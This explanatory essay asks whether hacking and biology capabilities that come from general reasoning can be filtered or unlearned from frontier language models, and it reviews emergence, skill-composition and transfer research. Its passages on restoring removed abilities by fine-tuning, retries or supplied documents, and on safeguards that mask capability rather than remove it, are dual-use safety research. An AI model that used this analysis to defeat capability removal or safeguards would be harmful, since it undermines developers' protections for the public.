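# Whether dangerous capabilities that come from general reasoning can be removed from frontier AI models without making them worse overall

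## What it means for a capability to be trained, emergent or removed

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of its abilities are dangerous. Models can help people break into computer systems, and developers worry that they could help someone make a biological weapon. The obvious first step for a developer who wants a useful model without such abilities is to leave the dangerous subject out of training.

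In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was still far better at them. When testers asked each model to write working attacks on flaws in a since-repaired version of the Firefox browser, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (2026). Anthropic attributes the gain to general improvement. If that is right, removing a model's hacking ability may also require giving up some of its programming ability, and it is unclear how much.

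The evidence on this is easy to misread, because people use "not trained on", "emergent" and "removed" for several different things.

### Where in training an ability can enter

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped to write, describes most of them. Developers first collect text and clean it, partly by removing duplicates and some harmful material. During pretraining, the model then learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This gives it broad knowledge. The knowledge relevant to hacking includes how programming languages behave, how operating systems manage memory, and what people have published about past attacks.

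Many developers add a middle stage, mid-training, which *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes as more pretraining on a small, high-quality set of reasoning data. Next comes post-training, which includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Reinforcement learning works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each problem.

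Hacking can also be checked, since an attack program either reads the protected file or it doesn't. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to train a model directly on attacks, which would be targeted training. But ordinary programming practice teaches much of the same routine of guessing what a piece of code does, running it, and revising the guess based on the result. A developer can leave every hacking exercise out of post-training and still train the model on this routine thousands of times.

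It is hard to establish how much each training stage contributes by studying commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect their pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses an experimental framework that controls what a model learns from at every stage. Models could extend their reasoning to rare contexts only if pretraining had included some exposure to those contexts, though a minimal amount was enough. With the same computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard tasks unlike the training data. The exposure result suggests that removing a subject completely from pretraining might prevent later stages from developing abilities that depend on it, but that leaving even a small amount in might be enough for those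 abilities to develop. The threshold may differ in the largest models.

"We did not train on X" can describe different policies. The mildest is to withhold practice, which means leaving tasks about X out of post-training while the model is still trained on whatever the internet contains about X. Opus 5 appears to fall under this policy. Anthropic's account of its training data lists public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. It mentions deduplication and classification as filtering methods, but not the removal of security material. A stricter developer would withhold the information itself by filtering data before or during pretraining, or would try to remove it from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Opus 5's progress is substantial evidence about withholding practice but very little evidence about the stricter policies.

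A developer who leaves "cyber tasks" out of training also has to decide what counts as one. Repairing a flaw in how a program handles memory is everyday software engineering, but it requires understanding the flaw, so it could also count as a cyber task. Two developers could classify such repairs differently and still make the same public statement about what they left out.

### Knowledge, skill and willingness

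Whether a model will hack a system when asked depends on its knowledge, skill and willingness, which are separable. Knowledge is what the model can state, such as what a particular function does or which versions of a program contain a certain flaw. Skill is what it can do with that knowledge, including noticing which facts matter and recovering when an attempt fails. A model can have one without much of the other, like a student who has memorised the chemistry textbook but cannot plan an experiment. Willingness is whether the model will do the task when asked. Capability includes knowledge and skill but not willingness. It is what the model can do when it is trying and its user has prompted it well.

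Most of the protection on today's models comes from training them to refuse dangerous requests or from adding safety classifiers, which are separate systems that monitor the conversation and block parts of it. Neither method reduces what the model could do. Two products that Anthropic released in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, illustrate this. Anthropic (2026) describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model". Mythos 5 had the highest cybersecurity scores of any model the company had evaluated. Fable 5 scored about as well as the much weaker Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the hacking requests and Anthropic's system passed them to Opus 4.8 to answer. The underlying model was still very good at hacking, but someone who saw only Fable 5's scores would conclude that it was bad at it.

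This is why evaluators who want to measure capability turn safeguards off. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Opus 5 without the production safeguards, and for some other tests it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards at all. Even then, a model can score below its ability if it stops too early. When Anthropic added software that told Opus 5 to keep going whenever it stopped early on the ExploitBench benchmark, its average score rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks, noted that allowing more text per attempt would probably have improved the results. Test scores therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do, and a low score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to prompt it.

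### Two meanings of "emergent"

In research on language models, "emergent" first had a narrower meaning than it often has now. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, when asked to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In another family, LaMDA, the same jump came at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and only PaLM, a model three times the size, succeeded. Nobody could have predicted these results by extrapolating from the smaller models. If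 dangerous abilities also emerge this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and discover that it can hack computer systems.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps may come from the way researchers keep score. Their argument is short enough to give in full. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that its average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following a power law $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative. The probability of getting a single token right is then

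$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which also climbs smoothly. But if the test gives credit only when all $k$ tokens of the answer are right, the score is roughly $p^k$. Take an answer of five tokens and let $p$ go from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The strict score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like an ability arriving. The expected number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, goes from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, which is a straight line. The model has improved by the same steady steps in both cases.

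Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, the small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had been too short to show. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that produced many of the claimed cases of emergence. More than 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

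This explains a lot, but probably not everything. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that error fell in small models while test scores stayed flat, and objected that strict marking of the final answer does not explain why the intermediate steps improve when they do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two large collections of exam questions with continuous measures, plotted the results against pretraining error instead of model size, and still found the turning point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models during training, which appear at the same moment in several continuous measures. As late as October 2026, a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still described the suddenness as contested.

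The scoring argument applies to hacking tests because a complete attack requires every step to succeed. ExploitBench grades 16 of these steps. With the keep-going prompts, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56, a little less than double. Opus 5 completed 99 attacks, while Opus 4.8 completed 2. If only complete attacks were counted, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

Developers now mostly use "emergent" in another sense, to mean that an ability came from general improvement rather than targeted training, even if the ability grew slowly. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the hacking abilities of that Anthropic model "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic uses the word in the same way for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet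 5, whose security skill it attributes to general capabilities rather than targeted training. The origin of an ability matters for removal because a developer can stop targeted training, but may have nothing specific to stop when the ability comes from general improvement.

Whether a capability appears suddenly or gradually does not show whether developers trained for it deliberately. Wei and colleagues describe models fine-tuned to write out their working when adding eight-digit numbers. The technique did nothing for the smallest models and began to help only at about 40 million parameters, so the ability appeared abruptly with scale even though researchers had trained for it. Hacking ability, by contrast, seems to have grown steadily and very fast over the last few years. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked it since 2023, from models that could barely complete beginners' exercises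 to ones that carry out attacks in several stages. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that such capabilities double every four months, down from eight. Such growth is alarming even without a sudden jump, but the growth rate does not show how much of the increase came from deliberate training.

Outsiders mostly have only the developers' word that these capabilities were not deliberately trained, and not everyone accepts it. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from the week Mythos Preview was announced, suggests that explicit reinforcement learning lay behind the model's leap in hacking. Anthropic's own wording also leaves open the possibility of some security training. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have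 these capabilities, which describes their aims and could be true even if the model's programming tasks included some security exercises. Only a comparison between two models that differ solely in whether they were trained on such exercises could settle how much the exercises matter.

### Rare facts and common inference

Whether a developer can remove an ability without harming the model's other abilities plausibly depends on what the ability consists of.

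One example is knowledge of a particular pathogen's properties. Someone had to measure these in a laboratory, and perhaps a handful of papers record the results. A reader with general knowledge of biology can make a reasonable estimate from related organisms, but can't work out the exact values. If a developer removes those papers and everything that quotes them from the training data, even a very capable model can only produce an estimate. The model's other abilities should barely change, because very few other questions depend on those measurements.

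The opposite case is finding a memory error in a program. Widely used languages such as C leave programmers to track which memory belongs to what, and a program that writes outside its assigned memory can corrupt something else, sometimes in a way an attacker can use. Finding the mistake means reading the code and working out how it handles inputs its author did not expect. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. FFmpeg numbered the parts of each picture with a counter that had no upper limit, but stored the numbers in a table with small entries and used the largest possible entry to mean "empty". If a picture had enough parts, a real number would look like the empty mark. Each of those facts belongs in an introductory programming course, but years of human review and automated testing had missed the combination. It is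 hard to say which documents a developer would delete from the training data to stop a model from noticing it, other than the ones that teach programming.

Carlini and colleagues also point out that the model cannot have memorised flaws of this kind from its training data, because nobody had known of them. This rules out recall of the particular flaw, but the model may well have read thousands of reports about similar flaws, and those reports may have taught it where to look. Only experiments can show how much worse the model would be at finding unknown bugs if it had never seen any security writing.

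Real abilities lie somewhere between the two cases. Turning a flaw into a working exploit seems to draw on more specialised knowledge than finding it does, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory, how its defences work and how experienced attackers deal with them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. Every model tested could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only Mythos Preview could regularly get past the protective barrier around the affected code. It achieved arbitrary code execution, the power to run any program on the target, for 21 of the 41 flaws. However, one of the benchmark's creators said there was no public information about the approach used in one of its exploits, so a model can work out a fair amount of the specialised material by inference.

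Biology and chemistry also involve reasoning as well as rare facts. Working out a molecule's structure from the way it absorbs light is largely reasoning, and Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points above its predecessor on tasks of this type in Anthropic's internal test. Because each subject contains both facts and inference, a developer who plans to remove "biology" or "hacking" will have to deal with both.

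### Three tests of removal

A developer who says a capability is gone is claiming that the model now performs badly on the forget domain (the subject to be removed), that it performs as well as before on the retain domain (everything else), and that nobody can restore the lost ability with little effort. Each claim needs its own measurement, because a method can easily satisfy two and fail the third. Refusal training, for instance, may leave general ability almost unchanged and make the model appear safe when tested with dangerous requests, while leaving the full capability available to anyone who gets past the refusals.

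Evaluators measure the fall in the forget domain by giving the model both factual questions and practical tasks, with the safeguards off and with real effort to get its best performance. They should grade partial progress as well as complete success, because the arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues also implies that a modest fall in reliability on each step can cause a sharp fall in complete successes. If an intervention lowers a model's reliability on each step of a twenty-step attack from 95% to 85%, complete successes fall from about 36% to 4%. The model can still do nearly everything it could do before, and a user who helps it past the occasional failed step will get most of the ability back. Even a model that fails 250 times out of 250 could have a true success rate of about 1%, which would give an attacker who makes a hundred attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

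Performance in the retain domain should be compared with that of the same model without the intervention, since broad degradation means a loss relative to that model. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at almost everything, which shows that avoiding cybersecurity tasks in training did not prevent progress. It does not show that avoiding them left other abilities unharmed, because nobody has published results for an Opus 5 that was trained on those tasks. Such a comparison is expensive at the frontier, where Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers can afford it when the models are small or the intervention comes late in training, so the available evidence tends to come from those cases.

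The choice of tests matters nearly as much. A model's broad average over history, law and mathematics may hold steady while it gets noticeably worse at debugging. Damage from removing hacking ability should show up first in debugging, since Carlini and colleagues observe that the same improvements help a model both patch flaws and exploit them.

To test whether a removed ability can return, researchers try to restore it themselves. They usually fine-tune the altered model on a small set of relevant examples and record how performance improves with the number of examples or the computing time. To interpret the results, they need to compare them with those of a model that never had the ability, trained on the same examples. If the altered model recovers much faster, the intervention hid the ability without destroying it. If both learn at the same speed, the removal was as thorough as possible,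 though it may still offer little protection when learning the ability from scratch takes little data or computing time. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

The risk that fine-tuning will restore a removed capability is greater for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, than for closed models, whose users can do only what the developer permits. A model with a search tool can also look up a missing fact in seconds, which makes removal less effective in the pathogen case, otherwise the easier of the two. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the test with the documents and tools that a real user would have.

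## Theoretical arguments about whether abilities can be separated

The pathogen's properties and the FFmpeg flaw point in opposite directions, and a developer would like to know in advance which of them a dangerous task resembles. One argument holds that serious dangerous tasks all resemble the FFmpeg flaw:

1. A dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer system, is a combination of ordinary skills: reading code, guessing what it does, testing the guess, planning several steps ahead.
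2. Those skills are what make the model useful.
3. Combining skills is itself a general ability, so a model that has the parts can put them together in ways it never saw in training.
4. So a developer can suppress the task only by weakening the skills or the ability to combine them, and either makes the model worse overall.

The conclusion follows only if the task consists entirely of ordinary skills. If any essential part is specific to the task, a developer can withhold that part. The conclusion also fails if models have to learn each combination of skills separately, because a developer can then withhold the combination the task requires and leave the individual skills intact.

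Few people dispute that the component skills are useful, and even fairly specialised knowledge may be useful. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new settings. The disagreement is about the premises on ordinary parts and free combination.

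### Rebuilding a capability from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues argue for both disputed premises in the case of unlearning. They describe knowledge, meaning facts or patterns that the model picked up from particular texts, as fairly localised. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge interact, often across several subjects, so it is spread more widely through the model's parameters. A harmful capability can therefore arise from pieces that are each harmless. In one of their examples, a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits reconstructs them from basic programming concepts.

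They also rank removal problems by how easily a developer can trace the target back to training data. Individual training examples are the easiest to trace. General knowledge repeated across many documents is harder, and knowledge that is dangerous only when certain people have it is harder still. Abilities that come from several basic skills working together are the hardest, because no particular set of documents accounts for them.

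This list of open problems describes possible reconstructions that nobody had measured, so it explains how removal could fail but not how often it does. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the benign data left after filtering. They write that the field has no practical theory for predicting emergent capabilities in the best models.

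They report that filtering seems to build more durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering than when it covers a niche topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar contrast between broad domains and narrow behaviours. This could be because models fill small gaps by inference from the surrounding material, or because niche topics are harder to filter accurately.

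### Why combinations might come free with scale

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give the premise about combining a mathematical form. They start from an empirical law for how a model's average prediction error, or loss, depends on its number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$:

$$L(N,D) = A + \frac{B}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{C}{D^{0.28}}$$

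The constant $A$ reflects the unpredictability of language, and no model's loss can fall below it. The other two terms reflect the model's limitations, and increasing both $N$ and $D$ tenfold roughly halves them.

Arora and Goyal then model language as a huge collection of short texts. Understanding each text takes $k$ skills, drawn at random from a large pool. For example, if a text says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", the reader has to work out who "they" are, which takes grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations and councils. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each text, and Arora and Goyal assume that its errors on these questions track the reducible part of the loss.

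The central step assumes that a model fails on some fraction $\theta$ of the texts and that a tenfold scale-up cuts this to $\theta/2$. If the texts are joined in random pairs, and a pair counts as failed when the larger model fails on either half, then at most $\theta$ of the pairs fail, which matches the smaller model's failure rate on single texts. Each text involves $k$ random skills, so each pair involves $2k$, which can be treated as $k$ random pairs of skills. The mathematics is then the same as before, so whatever the theory guaranteed about single skills in the smaller model, it also guarantees about pairs of skills in the larger one. Two more tenfold increases extend this to combinations of four skills and then eight.

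In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on ten billion tokens is good at single skills. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would then be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about $10^{32}$ such combinations, counting different orders separately. The training text can have contained only a minute share of them, so the model must be able to handle combinations it has never seen.

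If this is right, deleting every document that combines the dangerous skills achieves little, and less with each generation of models. But the guarantee holds only for text drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and once a developer has deleted all security writing, security problems no longer belong to that distribution. The guarantee also covers only most combinations of skills, so a particular dangerous one could be an exception. Models also acquire combinations of common skills sooner than combinations that include rare ones. Finally, Arora and Goyal cannot predict how fast skills develop within specialised areas such as science or coding, which are the areas that matter here.

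Other theorists assume that models combine skills less freely. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model can combine two skills it never saw together if enough training texts connect each of them to some third skill. If such connections are also necessary, a developer could in principle prevent the combination by removing the texts that provide them. That might be feasible for an isolated area of chemistry, but there are probably far too many connections between programming and software security.

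### Skills as separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a picture much friendlier to removal. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or a small procedure that the network either has or lacks. If one ranks the units by how often they help to predict text, the unit in place $k$ helps on a fraction of examples

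$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. They also suppose that a network needs some threshold number of relevant examples, $\tau$, to learn a unit. In a training set of $D$ examples, about $Dp_k$ are relevant to unit $k$, so learning reaches down the ranking to the unit $n$ for which $Dp_n = \tau$. This gives $n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. More data means more units, in order of how often they are useful, and the average loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small, sudden gains.

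In this model, a filter works whenever it pushes the number of relevant examples below $\tau$. The network then never learns the unit, and it performs worse only on the fraction $p_k$ of text where the unit would have helped. For a rare fact, the effect on overall performance is close to zero. However, an imperfect filter can delay learning without preventing it. If the filter misses 5% of the relevant documents, training on twenty times as much data with the same miss rate restores the original number of examples.

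Michaud and colleagues tested this theory by training networks on 500 artificial tasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three chosen digits was odd or even. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth curve. Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, predictions of most words improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Under the theory, this means that several units contribute to each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption". They also concede that the units may depend on one another, although their model treats them as independent.

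If predicting a single word uses several units, attacking a computer system must use a great many, and ordinary programming would need most of the same ones. So even if the theory is right about units and facts can therefore be separated, tasks may not be separable.

Researchers also disagree about what determines the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete units but proposes a "Domino" model of how they are learned. This model fits published measurements of how loss falls with training somewhat better, but fails in other respects. In September 2026, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) still listed frequency, imbalance between tasks, composition and broad prerequisites as competing explanations. If frequency determines what a model learns, deleting examples of one skill affects that skill, but if prerequisites do,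 the deletion may also remove whatever builds on it.

### Skills that depend on each other and share neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, dropped the independence assumption and built tasks that depend on one another. In each simple task, a network outputs whether the number of ones among four particular digits is odd or even. In the composite task, it does the same for all sixteen digits from four simple tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when the training data also included the simple tasks, but none of 40 did when trained on the composite task alone. The successful networks probably solved the four simple tasks in an early layer and combined the answers in a later one, which is far easier than learning the sixteen-digit task directly.

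Removing the simple tasks from training would almost certainly have prevented the networks from learning the composite one, but in a frontier model the simple tasks correspond to ordinary skills that everyone wants to keep. If those skills stay, the composite task takes much less training to learn, so a few documents that slip past a filter, or an attacker's small fine-tuning set, may have a large effect. However, all 27 successful networks had also trained on the composite task. The experiment therefore shows that learning the simple tasks makes the composite one learnable, but not whether a network would ever acquire it without training on it. The experiment's designers also describe the task as fairly contrived.

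To find out where trained networks store their skills, they took networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks and deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first task with a little retraining. This retraining often partly restored the second task too. The two tasks had no digits in common and so no logical connection, but the networks had stored them in overlapping places, to a degree that varied with the random starting point. A language model behaved similarly. When they cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code, deleting neurons at random and then retraining worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python.

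Overlap of this kind can be undone, at least on a small scale. Further training on the first task, with a penalty that pushed unneeded groups of connections towards zero, made the artificial networks lose the ability to do the second task, and no amount of pruning and retraining on the first task restored it. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the specialised versions of the language model had lost outside Python, so the experiment does not show that this works for real skills.

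Abilities can be inseparable in two ways. They can share storage, which is an accident of how the network is arranged, or one can need the other to work. Unlearning has to deal with both. Filtering before training avoids the storage problem, because the network never stores the unwanted skill, but it doesn't help when a dangerous task relies on the same skill as useful ones. The narrow-AI paper ends by leaving open how far abilities can be separated. If a model's generality comes from a large collection of task-specific mechanisms, developers should be able to extract some and leave others. If it comes from "a single unified algorithm", a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

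*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such dependencies in real language models. It tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were elementary, like turning "run" into "running", and others chained two or more of these, like producing "RUNNING". Models from different families learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Even two models trained on very different mixtures, one heavy in code and the other in ordinary prose, had a correlation of 0.87. Moderate changes to the data may therefore have little effect on the order in which models learn basic skills, although none of these tasks was specialised or dangerous.

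Models mostly managed composite tasks after their parts, as the dependency theory predicts, but in 22 of the 76 comparisons a model managed the composite task before at least one of its supposed components. This is a problem for attempts to block a capability by removing its prerequisites, because a person's list of what a task requires may not match what the model uses.

Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that combining elementary skills is a separate skill. They predicted a model's progress on a composite task from its progress on tasks that it represents similarly internally. The predictions became worse for every model when the researchers excluded other composite tasks and used only elementary ones. Composite tasks evidently share something that their elementary parts do not explain.

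### Whether combining needs its own practice

If combining is a separate skill, a model may not gain it automatically by learning the parts, and in most of the controlled experiments it does not.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented thousands of biographies and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer two kinds of question about them. One kind required facts the model had memorised, and the other required facts given in the prompt. They also asked questions that needed both, such as the occupation of the business partner of a newly appointed editor. The model that had practised the two skills separately got 35% right on familiar types of question. A model trained directly on combined questions got 90%, but fell to 18% when the questions involved unfamiliar relationships. The best results on unfamiliar questions came from teaching the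 separate skills first and then using reinforcement learning on combined questions. Reinforcement learning without the separate skills generalised poorly.

Other experiments also indicate that models need practice combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills until they had mastered both, but the models almost always failed on problems that required the two together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of algebra problems did not help a model that had never seen a worked example of a chain. After fine-tuning that included two-part chains, the same reinforcement learning produced large gains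 on chains of three to five parts. The paper notes that an earlier study had a more optimistic result, so the exact conditions under which models learn to combine skills are unsettled.

These results count against the claim that the ability to combine skills comes automatically, but much less against the claim that it is general, because practice at combining seems to carry over to new problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on two-part problems, where the answer to one question feeds into the next, and were then tested on three-part ones. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, against 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion scored 78% against 58%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models then solved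 larger puzzles and found solutions with structures they had not seen in training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

So the third premise probably needs rewording. Combining skills is a trained ability that extends some way beyond the combinations a model has practised. All these experiments used mostly artificial problems and models far smaller than frontier models, and they tested combinations within a single type of task. A frontier model gets a vast amount of practice at combining skills from ordinary programming work. Only transfer experiments can show how much of that practice carries over to other domains.

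### The case for bottlenecks

The opposing argument is that a dangerous task consists mostly of ordinary skills but also has a few steps that general reasoning does not supply, and success depends on those steps. Steps that require rare facts are the clearest candidates. In the quanta model, an AI does not learn a fact that appears in fewer than a threshold number of training examples, however good it is at everything else.

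Tacit technique may be another bottleneck. Skilled people know a good deal that they have never written down, such as how a procedure looks when it is starting to go wrong. A model trained on text will have little of this knowledge to begin with, so filtering its training data hardly matters. The bottleneck depends more on whether the model can learn the technique by practice. It can in software, because a computer can run thousands of attempts and return the result of each. In a laboratory, each attempt uses materials and may take weeks. This is a reason to expect bottlenecks to limit models more in biology than in hacking, though the argument is based on how people learn, and models may need less hands-on experience than people do.

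The third candidate is practice on long tasks. The experiments on combining skills support it fairly directly, since in them a model can have every component skill and still do badly until it has trained on the whole task. If the same is true of attacks on computer systems, leaving such attacks out of reinforcement learning would hold a model back. A natural place to look for this effect would be the gap between a model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them. But training on long programming tasks gives a model closely related practice.

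Removing knowledge blocks a dangerous capability only if the model can't get that knowledge from elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions whether developers can target dual-use subjects for removal at all, and observes that users can put the missing information in the prompt. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. They think it plausible that a model without this knowledge would be worse at finding the right paper, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test in large models.

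### A twenty-step example

When reliability is the bottleneck on a long task, a small general gain in reliability can more than double the success rate, even without training on that task. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, like the attack in the earlier example, and that each step succeeds or fails independently. A success rate of 0.95 per step gives $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36, for the whole task. A rate of 0.97 gives 0.54, and 0.99 gives 0.82.

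Now let two of the 20 steps depend on skill that the developer has withheld, so that the model succeeds at each of them only half the time. Its chance of completing the task falls from 0.82 to

$$0.99^{18} \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.21.$$

An ordinary 20-step task that doesn't include those two steps still succeeds with probability 0.82. To lower the dangerous task's success probability to 0.21 by weakening the model generally, the developer would have to reduce reliability on every step to about 0.925, and every ordinary task of that length would fall to 0.21 as well. This is the most favorable case for withholding. Withholding also limits the effect of later general improvement, because even a model that never fails at the other 18 steps completes the dangerous task only a quarter of the time.

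But if the model can try each of the two difficult steps three times, its chance of passing each one rises from 0.5 to $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, and its chance of completing the task returns to about 0.64. How far retries help depends mostly on how weak the model was at those steps:

| Success per try at each of the two steps | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
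| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.008 |

Withholding a skill therefore works when it makes a few necessary steps nearly impossible and retries are scarce. If it only makes those steps unreliable, a model that keeps retrying will get past them, as long as it can detect its failures and they have few consequences. Software tasks often meet both conditions, although an attacker on a live system may get caught after one mistake. If a user or a search engine can supply the missing skill, the chance of success returns to 0.99 for each of the two steps and 0.82 for the whole task.

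Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and relying on it can make the estimate too high or too low. A model that fails because it lacks a particular fact will probably fail again on the next try. If "half the time" means that the model can handle half of all targets and never the other half, three tries are no better than one, and success stays at 0.21. If the two steps depend on the same piece of knowledge, so that a model that can do one can always do the other, success on a single try is 0.42, twice the figure under independence.

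## Experiments on how reasoning skill carries over between domains

Transfer occurs when training in one subject improves performance in another, for example if programming practice makes a model better at hacking. Researchers can test for transfer by training a model on one subject and evaluating it on others. They often train on mathematics, and they mostly use open-weight models far smaller than frontier models.

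### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that other groups had trained to reason. Most models that did well in mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. The exceptions had usually been trained with reinforcement learning, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

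Those models differed in many ways besides training method, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters that had only been through the early stages of training, and trained copies of it on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions, and the training rewarded it only for correct final answers. The scores are percentages:

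| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

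Reinforcement learning and imitation taught the model almost the same amount of mathematics. But reinforcement learning also raised its programming score by 11 points, though the training included no programming tasks, while imitation lowered it by 8. A likely reason is that imitation trains a model to match another model's style in every sentence it writes. In one test, Huan and colleagues gave both trained copies of the model a short puzzle and counted the tokens in their answers that the original model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement-learning copy's answer had 15 such tokens, and the imitation copy's had 390. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train coding agents, so frontier models get plenty of the kind of training that carries over.

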